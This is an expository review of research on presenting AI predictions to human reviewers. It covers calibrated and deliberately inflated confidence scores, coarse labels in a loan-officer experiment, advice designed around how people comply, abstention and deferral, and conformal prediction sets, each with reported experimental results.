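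Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the system's confidence aligned with the reviewer's if the chance of a positive case never falls when either or both become more confident. When this holds perfectly, some rule that follows the reviewer's assumption is optimal. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the score at each level of the reviewer's confidence, as described in the previous section. In the example, the system would replace 80% with 60% when the reviewer's suspicion was low and with 90% when it was high. The reviewer could then safely treat higher scores as stronger reasons to investigate.

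The practical benefit is uncertain. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* reports a card game in which players guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile after seeing some of the other cards. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the least aligned group. But the researchers created these groups by changing which cards the players saw, and an office can't choose its reviewers' evidence this way. Adjusting the AI's confidence instead improved results by only about 2 points.

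Alignment might also make a system easier to learn. Suppose a reviewer has four levels of confidence and the system has ten. Without alignment, the reviewer may have to learn the best decision for each of the 40 combinations, but with perfect alignment they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence. Corvelo Benz and colleagues measure this difference by regret, the total loss compared with always using the best rule. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of system confidence and T decisions, any learner's worst-case regret grows at least in proportion to √(H × B × T). Under perfect alignment, their algorithm keeps regret within a constant multiple of √(H × T × log T), however many confidence levels the system has.

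In tests on data from the card game and four other tasks, algorithms that assumed the chance of a positive case rises with the system's confidence had lower regret than one that did not, except when predicting incomes from census data, where the assumption fitted poorly. The learners in these tests were algorithms, not people. The proofs also assume that the learner sees every outcome and that the model never changes, so they do not apply to many of the offices where learning is hardest.

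### Showing the wrong number on purpose

If people give a calibrated score too little weight, a designer might exaggerate it to compensate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, then altered the AI's displayed confidence to improve their final answers. Their experiments covered four tasks and hundreds of participants. They suggest that people can do better when an AI appears more confident than it really is. (The researchers measured both the accuracy of the final answers and people's confidence in them, and more confidence is an improvement only if it is justified.)

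Suppose a reviewer gives the log-odds of every score half the weight they should. The reviewer will treat a correct score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, as odds of only 2 to 1. If the display shows 94% instead, or odds of 16 to 1, the reviewer will treat it as odds of 4 to 1, which is correct.

But the same display would mislead a colleague who takes scores at face value. If both mistakes are equally bad, this colleague should override the flag when the contrary evidence has a likelihood ratio below 1 to 4, but with the inflated score they would override only when it is below 1 to 16. The correction may also stop working as reviewers gain experience. If they learn to discount inflated scores, as participants did in the dots experiment, the designer would have to exaggerate more to get the same effect.

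Inflating a score also raises an ethical objection, because it misstates the evidence to the person responsible for the decision. Fregosi and colleagues warn that it could worsen overreliance in high-stakes work, especially if users can't see that the confidence is wrong. Li and Yang's team worry that someone could use the same technique to manipulate people against their own interests. These objections apply less to aligned confidence, because calibrating a score separately for each level of the reviewer's confidence adds information and can keep the number accurate. Designers can also simplify a score without giving a false number, as the next section discusses.

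An inaccurate display may be more defensible in training. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 beginners estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type associated with cancer. Each practised with either the overly cautious network, its recalibrated version or labels alone, then worked without help. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with their reliability error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. Accuracy improved by about 3 to 4 percentage points in all three groups. The beginners started out far too certain, and those who saw the cautious display apparently learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells were difficult.

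The researchers do not think this justifies secretly misreporting a model's confidence. They recommend keeping the calibrated probability available and disclosing when a version has been altered for teaching. Their participants knew the network was about 94% accurate, but they did not test whether the cautious display would still work if people also knew its probabilities were too low.

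## When a well-placed label works better than a score

Coarsening means replacing a detailed score with a few categories. Blackwell's result implies that an ideal reasoner never gains from this, but a person who gives a score the wrong weight sometimes can. Lenders already use coarsening. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) gives the example of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American companies that buy home loans from lenders. Their underwriting systems sort applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible".

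### How pooling corrects a misread score

Suppose a calibrated system gives a loan applicant a 58% chance of repaying on time. The lender considers a bad loan and a lost good customer equally harmful, so it should approve everyone above 50%. Ella, a loan specialist, reads the same application and puts the chance at 40%. The system has already used everything in the application, so her reading adds no information and the right figure is still 58%. But Ella averages the two figures, gets 49% and turns the applicant down.

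Now suppose the screen shows only "above 50%", and Ella knows that 78% of applicants with this label repay. She averages 40% and 78%, gets 59% and approves the loan. With the score on her screen, she would have approved anyone at 60% or more, so her only mistake was rejecting applicants between 50% and 60%. The label groups those applicants with stronger ones, and the group's repayment rate is high enough that she approves them too.

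The label can also cause mistakes. If Ella's own reading were 15%, a displayed score of 90% would bring her average to 52.5%, and she would rightly approve. The label would bring it to only 46.5%, and she would turn down a very good applicant. If 30% of applicants labelled "below 50%" repay, Ella follows the label whenever her own reading is between 22% and 70%. Outside that range, the label doesn't change her decision. Whether she does better overall with the label than with the score depends on how often her readings are extreme.

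Pooling scores under one label can also restrain someone who trusts a system too much. If Ella were so impressed by the system that she approved applicants with scores of 45%, a label could group those scores with lower ones.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a person misweighs evidence, a designer who knew how that person had read an application could choose a yes-or-no label that would help them more than the full score. Designers rarely know this, so they have to choose one threshold for all readings. Moving it changes both which applicants get a "yes" and how convincing a "yes" is. Raising it from 50% to 70% makes "yes" stronger evidence, so more people will act on it, but makes "no" weaker evidence.

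The best single threshold is close to the cost-based threshold from the first section, which suits decisions based on the score alone. This holds if a small change in the threshold barely affects who follows the label, and if the people who follow it have much the same evidence as everyone else.

### An experiment with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested this in late 2024 with 150 American loan officers, underwriters and processors (149 in the paper's account of its design), who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged simplified versions of real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show whether the applicant repaid on time. After ten practice decisions, they judged ten applications under each of five conditions, in random order. They saw either no AI output, the system's probability of repayment, or a message saying whether that probability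 was above or below a single threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%. They earned 10 cents for each correct decision, whether it was an approval or a denial, so the theory predicted that 50% would be the best threshold.

| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

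Specialists were most accurate with the 50% label, scoring 4 percentage points higher than with the probability and 6 points higher than with no AI. With that label, they took about 43 seconds per application, roughly 7% less time than with the probability. With the 30% and 70% labels, they were about as accurate as with no AI. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time, so the specialists added little on their own.

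The advantage over the probability shrinks to 2.9 points when the analysis accounts for some applications being harder than others. It remains statistically significant, but the margins of error appear to be calculated as if all 7,450 decisions were independent, although each specialist made 50 of them.

The specialists behaved somewhat like Ella. When they saw the probability, they gave their own estimates too much weight. When they saw the 50% label, they tended to follow it if their own estimate was between 40% and 90%, and to rely on their own judgment otherwise. Most of the improvement came from approving creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have turned down, especially when their own estimates were in the middle range.

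### Fewer overrides, or better ones

These specialists had no information that the system lacked. It had used every detail on their screens, and among applicants with the same score, the specialists' own estimates did not help predict who would repay. An override could be right only by luck. If the specialists had followed the 50% label every time, they would have been right on 82% of applications, so their overrides lowered their accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

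The label helped by bringing the specialists' decisions closer to the system's. This is good evidence that a well-placed label can reduce unjustified overrides. It does not show that labels support correct overrides, because the specialists had no evidence that could have justified one. A benefits officer may have such evidence, such as a bank letter the system never saw, and the earlier worked example showed how a label can lead that officer to override the wrong flags. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which people have information the system lacks, such as interviews.

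If accuracy were all that mattered in the loan experiment, the lender should have automated the decisions. But Dreyfuss and Hoong assume that a person must make the final decision, partly because American lenders remain liable for discriminatory or faulty lending. Under that constraint, the label limits the damage from human discretion.

### When overruling a label feels costly

A recommendation may influence people for reasons other than the information in it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a decision-maker who treats the recommended action as a reference point and suffers an extra loss when going against it turns out to be a mistake. A judge, for example, might fear a backlash after releasing someone the system recommended jailing. The loss could also be psychological, since people tend to feel losses more strongly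 than equal gains.

In lending, let C_D be the cost of a default, C_L the cost of losing a good customer, and Δ the extra personal cost of a default that follows an override. A specialist facing a "deny" label will approve only if the chance of default is at most

C_L / (C_D + C_L + Δ).

With C_D and C_L both equal to 1 and no extra cost, the limit is 50%. If Δ is also 1, the limit falls to about 33%. A specialist who learns from a phone call that the applicant has a new job, and correctly puts the chance of default at 40%, should approve the loan but will deny it, even though the private information justifies an override.

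In this model, the designer should give a recommendation less often if people are reluctant to overrule it. For example, a lender whose staff are afraid to overrule a "deny" label would use that label only in clearer cases. The designer could also give no recommendation when the system is unsure, which the next section covers. Replacing the label with a score may not remove the problem, because people can read a high risk score as a recommendation.

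Dreyfuss and Hoong's model leaves out the extra penalty a reviewer may face for wrongly overruling a label. Their participants earned bonuses for accuracy and faced no such penalty, and a reluctance to overrule the 50% label would have made them more accurate. In an office where reviewers have useful information of their own, the same reluctance could keep them from making the overrides they are employed to make.

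### Advice designed around compliance

In their later paper on hiring recommendations, McLaughlin and Spiess ask which advice leads to the best final decisions, given how people respond to it. For each applicant, they consider what the manager would decide after seeing "hire", "don't hire" or no recommendation. They assume a recommendation never pushes the manager in the opposite direction, so the manager either complies with it or ignores it. A recommendation can therefore improve a decision only if the manager would comply with it and would otherwise have made a mistake.

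The best recommendation can therefore differ from the system's best guess about the applicant. For example, 100 applicants might look identical to the system, though only 60 of them would do well in the job. A manager interviews them all and hires the 40 who impress her, whatever the system recommends. She is unsure about the other 60, so she follows the recommendation.

| | Applicants | Would do well |
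|---|---|---|
| Impressed the manager | 40 | 36 |
| Left her unsure | 60 | 24 |

A system deciding alone should hire all 100 applicants, since most would do well, and it would make 40 mistakes. If it recommends "hire" to the manager, she also hires everyone and makes the same 40 mistakes. If it recommends "don't hire", she hires only the 40 who impressed her and makes 28 mistakes, 4 by hiring bad applicants and 24 by rejecting good ones. "Don't hire" is the wrong recommendation for most applicants, but it changes the decision only for the 60 she rejects, 36 of whom would have done badly.

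McLaughlin and Spiess tested the approach in an online experiment in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. They randomly assigned participants to recommendation algorithms built on different assumptions about compliance. People did best with an algorithm that assumed they would follow advice only when uncertain. With this algorithm, they made better decisions than both unassisted people and the best algorithm acting alone.

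That second comparison makes this study a useful counterpart to the loan experiment. The participants could not have beaten the best algorithm by copying its decisions, so their own judgements must have added something. This is some evidence that simple recommendations can allow good overrides when a designer plans for them. However, the stakes were hypothetical, and the participants judged applicants whose true ability the researchers already knew.

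An office would find it harder to learn how its staff comply with labels, and their habits could change. If the manager in the example came to trust the system and followed "don't hire" every time, she would reject all 60 good applicants. She might also reasonably take "don't hire" to mean that an applicant would probably do badly, when the chance of success is 60%. A message such as "if you are unsure after the interview, don't hire" would be more honest and would warn her against following it blindly.

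McLaughlin and Spiess also consider designers who know only how people decide without help. If people are more likely to follow the system in cases they tend to get wrong, the designer should train it on those mistakes instead of on applicants' outcomes alone.

### Measuring whether detail helps

The loan and hiring experiments each tested a handful of displays. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky offer a way to compare many possible displays using data from one. They ask people to classify cases while showing them a calibrated probability, x, that the answer is "true". They then estimate V(x), the share of cases people classify correctly at each value of x. They call V a sufficient statistic because, under their main assumption, a designer needs to know nothing else about human behaviour to find the most accurate policy.

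The shape of V, people's accuracy at each displayed probability, determines whether to pool scores. In the fact-checking data, people who saw a probability of 24% were right about 73% of the time, and those who saw 81% were right about 79% of the time. If a designer pooled equal numbers of these cases, the correct probability to display for the group would be 52.5%, where people were right only about 63% of the time. Pooling would therefore reduce accuracy from 76% to 63%. This happens because V is convex, meaning that the curve lies below a straight line drawn between any two of its points. If the curve lay above the line instead, pooling would help. That could happen if people stopped checking facts for themselves whenever they saw an informative score.

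A designer who can automate some cases also compares V(x) with the system's accuracy if it answers "true" (x) or "false" (1 − x), and assigns each case to the most accurate of the three options.

The main assumption is that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or the mix of scores behind it. This fails if people and the system have the same information. Suppose a displayed 50% covers an equal mix of cases that the system correctly scores at 100% and 0%. A person with the same information would get them all right, but would have to guess on a case that the system itself scored at 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong criticise the assumption for this reason, since their specialists and system had overlapping information.

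Agarwal and colleagues estimated V from 1,501 people who each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. The researchers took the probabilities from GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2024, and recalibrated them. Participants could look things up online. In a second round, 2,000 other people tried five policies.

| What people saw | Did the system decide confident cases itself? | Correct answers |
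|---|---|---|
| No score | No | 68.9% |
| One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | No | 72.5% |
| The exact score | No | 72.3% |
| No score | Yes | 74.7% |
| The exact score | Yes | 74.9% |

The figures in the last two rows include the statements that the system classified without human help. Predictions from the first-round data were within 1.6 percentage points of all five results. The largest error was for people who saw no score. They did slightly better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the system were also a little easier for them.

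A score clearly helped people who had to judge every statement, but three levels helped as much as the exact number. The three-level version displayed the average probability for each group, so it did not test colours or labels such as "true". Agarwal and colleagues did not test a two-way label either, but when they changed the designer's goal from accuracy to getting people to follow the system, their calculations favoured a two-way signal much like the one in the loan experiment. This helps to reconcile the two studies. For the loan specialists, following the system and being accurate were effectively the same goal, but the fact-checkers could find evidence that the system lacked, so the two goals sometimes conflicted.

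The fact-checkers were more accurate than the system when its probability was between about 33% and 69%. Outside that range, they would have been more accurate if they had accepted its answer. At 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the system did no better than chance. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the system rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%, but this drop in effort was too small to justify hiding the score.

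A more accurate system can leave people less to add. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, correctly classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements when it could search the web. Using V from the earlier participants, they predict that the best policy would still leave 14% of statements to people, but would improve accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over full automation. They did not test this prediction with new participants.

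### How radiologists and fact-checkers weigh a probability

People can respond too little to a system because they doubt it or because they trust their own judgement too much. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting the fact-checkers' overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, out of a possible gain of 2.2, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have added only 0.1.

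They contrast this with a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, in which professional radiologists assessed the same cases with and without AI predictions. That experiment found neglect of the AI but no overconfidence. The two groups can be compared with a simple equation:

log-odds of the final judgement = b × log-odds of the AI's probability + c × log-odds of the person's own estimate.

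If half of all patients have a disease, and the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's given whether the patient has it, both weights should be 1. The last column of the table applies each pair of weights to a patient for whom the AI shows 90% and the doctor's own estimate is 25%.

| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own estimate (c) | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner | 1 | 1 | 75% |
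| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 40% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 50% |

A radiologist with these weights who had no opinion either way would treat the AI's 90% as about 64%. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. The comparison can't show whether this explanation is right, because the tasks differed as well as the people.

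The radiologists' judgements also overlapped with the AI's, and Dreyfuss and Hoong cite the experiment as an example of correlation neglect, the double counting of evidence that a person and a system share. Withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases. One limitation is that accuracy was measured against the averaged opinions of leading experts, not against what later happened to the patients.

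Pooling scores is appealing partly because it could counter under-response to the system without the designer needing to know whether people doubt the system or overrate themselves. But radiologists, unlike the loan specialists, may see something that the system has missed. A label that made them defer more often could correct some of their mistakes and create others, and the loan experiment doesn't show which would be more common.

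### Who sets the threshold and who has the discretion

The 50% label worked in the loan experiment because the researchers set equal rewards for correct approvals and correct denials. A real lender might lose four times as much from a default as from turning away a good customer. By the cost-based rule, it should approve only applicants with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and a label set at 50% would lead its staff to approve loans that are too risky. Whoever chooses the threshold decides how to weigh the two mistakes, and a reviewer who sees only the label can do little to weigh them differently.

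A label can also lose its whole advantage over a score if its threshold is badly placed. Specialists were 5 points less accurate with the threshold at 30%, and 7 points less accurate with it at 70%, than with it at 50%. In both cases they were no more accurate than when they saw the probability. Staff in Amsterdam could not have told from the words "research-worthy" whether a shift in the base rate had made the threshold too low. An office that uses labels needs to check outcomes regularly and move the threshold when the model or the applicants change.

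Letting reviewers choose the threshold might not solve the problem. When Dreyfuss and Hoong asked the specialists which threshold they preferred, many chose one above 50%. That was a mistake under the experiment's rewards, and Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that it reflects training in picking out clearly good applicants. But it could be a sensible habit in a job where defaults are expensive. Given a choice of display, 69 specialists wanted the probability, 45 wanted a label and 35 wanted no AI.

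Dreyfuss and Hoong also propose setting the threshold separately for each person. They estimate from the specialists' past decisions that 55% of them would do best with the 50% label, 30% with the 70% label and 15% with the 30% label. They predict that assigning labels this way would raise accuracy by a further 2.5 percentage points, but they have not yet tested it.

If an applicant scores 60%, such a scheme could show one specialist "above 50%" and another "below 70%". Both messages are true, and Dreyfuss and Hoong consider coarsening non-deceptive because the designer discloses the threshold. But the first message favours approval and the second favours denial, and the designer chooses which one each specialist sees by predicting how they will respond. The specialists can still overrule the system, but much of the discretion has passed to the designer. If applicants can hold only the specialist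 to account, perhaps nobody will have to explain why the two specialists were given different thresholds.

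## Withholding an answer on boundary cases

Most of the systems described so far give an output for every case. A system can instead abstain, giving no answer on doubtful cases and passing them to a person. This takes two thresholds instead of one. Suppose a benefits office sets them at 0.2 and 0.8. The system computes a fraud score for each application, labels the application "fraud" if the score is 0.8 or more and "no fraud" if it is below 0.2, and gives no label to anything in between. A reviewer decides those cases from the file. The labels the system does give may take effect without a check or go to a reviewer as advice.

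### How wide to make the doubtful band

Suppose a calibrated system processes 1,000 applications. It is 95% confident about 600 of them, 85% about 200, 75% about 100, 65% about 60 and 55% about 40. The reviewer decides 80% of the cases in each group correctly, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

| Cases passed on | Reviewer's workload | Error rate on automated cases | Automated mistakes | Reviewer's mistakes | All mistakes |
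|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.4% | 124 | 0 | 124 |
| Confidence below 60% | 40 | 11.0% | 106 | 8 | 114 |
| Below 70% | 100 | 9.4% | 85 | 20 | 105 |
| Below 80% | 200 | 7.5% | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Below 90% | 400 | 5.0% | 30 | 80 | 110 |

The error rate on automated cases falls every time the band widens, but the total number of mistakes starts to rise once the reviewer gets cases that the system classifies more accurately than the reviewer does. The first 40 reviews prevent 10 mistakes, and the last 200 add 10. An office that tracked only the error rate on automated cases would keep widening the band.

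The band should surround the cost-based threshold from the first section, which is not always 0.5. If the reviewer never makes mistakes, reviewing a case saves the expected cost of the system's better guess, which is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. That saving is largest at the threshold, where the two are equal. If a needless investigation is four times as bad as a missed fault, the threshold is 0.8, so an application scoring 0.8 deserves review more than one scoring 0.5.

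Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, simulated the choice of band. They drew scores for 10,000 cases from a distribution with one peak near 0 and another near 1, tried 900 pairs of thresholds, and ran each pair 100 times. They measured performance by F1, which combines PPV with the hit rate and equals 1 when both are perfect. If people could review 20% of cases, the best thresholds gave an F1 of about 0.93. (A rough calculation from the same distribution gives about 0.88 with no review.) Reviewing more cases brought smaller and smaller gains.

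They then applied the method to their company's own record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for these records, so the estimate depends on the assumptions that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers are always right. An overconfident system would also have produced a high estimate. Assuming perfect reviewers also rules out the harm from extra review shown in the last row of the table.

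### Training a system to defer

A fixed confidence cut-off doesn't account for whether the reviewer would do better than the system. In the example of Clara and David, the two imaginary reviewers from the section on confidence scores, accuracy rises from 75% to 81% with David if the system withholds its answer on every case below 70% confidence. With Clara it falls to 73%, because she is less accurate than the system even on the cases where its confidence is lowest.

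Learning to defer takes the reviewer's abilities into account. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions: a classifier, which predicts the label, and a "rejector", which chooses whether the classifier or the person should decide. The training data must include the person's own decisions on past cases. A mistake counts against the pair whichever of them made it. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the ideal rule, which is to pass a case on when

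P(the reviewer is right about this case) ≥ P(the system's best label is right).

Both probabilities depend on the details of the case. The system might therefore send the reviewer an application that has a strange bank balance and a score of 0.85, if the reviewer usually has letters that explain such balances. It might keep one with a score of 0.6, if it has employment records that the reviewer doesn't. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) gives a medical example, in which the system has only a chest X-ray and the doctor also has the patient's records.

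This approach needs more data than a fixed cut-off, and a rule fitted to one reviewer may work badly for another. The approach could also send reviewers more cases than they have time for. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) adds limits on each expert's workload and weights some mistakes more heavily than others.

Two experiments suggest that people decide a case differently when a system has passed it to them than when no system is involved, although developers tend to assume otherwise.

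### What to tell the reviewer

An office can pass a case to a human reviewer without comment, say that the system was unsure, or say so and show the label the system would have chosen. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, compared these options using photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. Their system judged whether each photograph contained an animal and passed about 1% of them to human reviewers. Its judgment was right for 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it passed to reviewers.

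The researchers showed 80 passed-on images to 198 people recruited online, with 20 images under each message. Participants did not know that the system had passed on all 80. Accuracy in the last two rows comes from the reported averages.

| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The system deferred | 61.9% |
| The system's tentative label | 56–57% |
| Both | About 59% |

Telling people that the system had deferred helped. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people may have realised the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure effort. Showing the tentative label did harm. Showing it alone raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the label was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the label was wrong. People already agreed with the system on most of the images it got right, so a correct label had less room to help.

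That result depends on how often the tentative labels are right. The researchers picked images so that exactly half the labels were right. On all passed-on images, the system's accuracy was 57.7%. At that rate, the same gains from right labels and losses from wrong ones would leave people only about 0.7 points worse off with the label, and above about 63% the label would help. The case for hiding the label is therefore strongest when the system is close to guessing.

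A later test with professionals had a less encouraging result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with trouble breathing in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. Clinicians first judged three cases alone. For six more, one group saw the system's predictions for all three conditions. The second group saw "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. The table covers the conditions for which the system withheld a prediction from the second group.

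| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding bad predictions prevented the extra needless treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed in advance that it didn't mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions whose predictions they could see. Bondi and colleagues' participants had a single question to answer, so they never saw a missing prediction next to visible ones. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that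 difference.

Everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness might explain some of the decline relative to working alone. The experiment favored abstention because the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. Clinicians in the abstention group therefore never saw a wrong prediction, whereas a real system would show them some.

Abstaining may also change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave people eight personal finance decisions each and analysed results from 455 participants. For about half the participants, the AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53% accepted that advice if the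 AI had abstained earlier, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among the others, the figures were 68% and 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the first result to a lighter mental burden. However, the comparison group received worse than ordinary advice, because on two decisions the AI recommended a particular good option even to people who had already chosen an equally good one. This may have put confident participants off. The AI also abstained at random, so the study did not test whether abstaining on doubtful cases improves decisions.

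### Prediction sets

When a case could have many labels, a system can list every label it cannot rule out at a chosen error rate, a middle option between answering and abstaining. This list is a prediction set, usually built by conformal prediction.

Suppose a clinic wants the correct diagnosis to be missing from at most 10% of the sets of diagnoses its system lists. The developer takes 99 past cases that the model was not trained on and notes the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each. The 90th highest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15%, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. A skin mark with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% gets a set of two diagnoses, and one with a probability of 97% for a harmless mole gets a set of one. If there are only two possible labels, a set that contains both amounts to abstaining.

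With α as the chosen error rate, the method guarantees that

P(the set contains the correct label) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new cases come from the same mix as the past ones. But it applies to the average over all cases, not to each individual case. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are easy to diagnose and their sets contain the right answer 97.5% of the time, while the sets for the other 200 contain it only 60% of the time. Overall coverage is 90%, but a specialist who sees only the 200 difficult patients would find the right answer missing from 40% of the sets.

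A set also leaves out the odds that a reviewer needs for the override rule. Two diagnoses in a set might be equally likely, or one might be five times as likely as the other, and a doctor with a relevant test result should treat these situations differently. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) similarly argues that the best way for a decision-maker to use a set is not fully defined. Sets can also contain labels that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with several experts' labels for the same cell images, and found that the sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones.

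### Do sets improve decisions?

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Some had no help, some saw a model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set, a list of labels that was shorter when the model was more certain. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

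On every task, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three labels. For emotions, they were right 59% of the time with conformal sets and 55% with three labels. But the model's first choice was right 67% of the time, and on two of the three tasks people would have done better by copying it. They couldn't do so when a set had several labels, because the researchers hid the model's ranking. Conformal sets gave the largest advantage when they contained only one label, as an ordinary answer does.

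*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared prediction sets against a single prediction shown with its confidence score, which the trial did not do. Its 600 participants chose among 1,000 possible labels for each image. Accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with the top prediction and its score, 64% with the top ten and their scores, and 66% with conformal sets.

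These averages combine larger differences in both directions. Half the images were corrupted, unlike those the model had learned from. On easy corrupted images, people were right about 90% of the time with the top prediction and 80% with sets. On one group of hard corrupted images, they were right 45% of the time with sets, 24% with no help and 17% with the top prediction, which was usually wrong. On another hard group, where sets averaged 91 labels, people did no better with sets than with no help.

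Prediction sets may work better if people must choose from them. In the human study in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), participants limited to the labels in the set outperformed those who could also pick "Other". Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues extended the idea to a series of linked decisions in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). They tested it with 1,600 people playing a game about containing wildfires and report that narrowing the players' options improved their decisions.

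The restriction works by preventing overrides, including correct ones. If 10% of sets lack the right label, even a perfect reviewer must get 10% of cases wrong. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, count a case as harmful when someone who would have been right without the set is wrong because of it. They offer a way to keep the rate of such cases below a chosen limit, but find that reducing harm also lowers average accuracy. An office that wants reviewers to catch the system's mistakes would have to keep "Other" as an option.

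The burden may also fall more heavily on some groups. According to *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024), prediction sets tend to omit the right label more often for groups that are harder to classify. A developer can equalise coverage by giving those groups larger sets, but larger sets are less useful to the person deciding.

### Confident mistakes and a stream of hard cases

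Abstention can't catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence. In the worked example, withholding an answer on every case below 80% confidence still leaves 60 mistakes among the automated cases, which no reviewer will see. An overconfident system leaves more. In Cao and colleagues' skin cancer experiment, a cut-off at 70% raw confidence would have caught only one of the system's three mistakes. If confident labels take effect without review, the office needs to check a random sample of them to learn how many are wrong.

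The cases passed to reviewers are harder than average. Individual volunteers labelled the ordinary mix of Serengeti images with about 96% accuracy, while Bondi and colleagues' participants achieved 58% on passed-on images with no message. These were different people, but most of the gap probably reflects the images. A manager who used the 96% figure to plan staffing or set accuracy targets would greatly overestimate reviewers' accuracy on passed-on images.

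For the same reason, the time saved can be smaller than it looks. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would cut human work from 302 hours a month to 3. They reach 302 hours by allowing ten seconds for every image, but they also say that easy images take one second. At one second per image, the original work would take about 30 hours.

Reviewers who see only the cases the system passes on, along with its tentative labels, will find it wrong nearly half the time in a setting like the Serengeti, and may come to distrust it on cases where it is almost always right. They also see few ordinary cases to compare with a strange one. Mixing in some cases that the system classified confidently, without telling reviewers which they are, would help with both problems and provide the random sample needed to find confident mistakes.

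## The reviewer's own confidence, the order of work and the choice of answers

A reviewer who disagrees with a system must compare two uncertain judgements, the system's and their own. Suppose a system labels a benefits application "fraud" with 70% confidence, and an officer who has read the file is 80% sure that it is not fraudulent. If half of all applications are fraudulent, both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the two judgements rest on separate evidence, the override rule is to follow the judgement with the higher confidence. Combining the two judgements gives a 37% chance of fraud, so the officer should override the system.

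This works only if the officer's confidence and the system's are both accurate. An officer who feels 80% sure but is right in only 60% of such cases will also override the flag, even though the chance of a fault is 61%. An officer who feels 60% sure but is right in 80% of such cases will accept the flag and be wrong 63% of the time. The system's score is perfectly calibrated in both cases, so recalibrating it would not help either officer.

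### How self-confidence affects switching

In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people identified objects in distorted photographs and marked their confidence as low, medium or high before seeing an AI's answer. They changed their answers less often when they were more confident.

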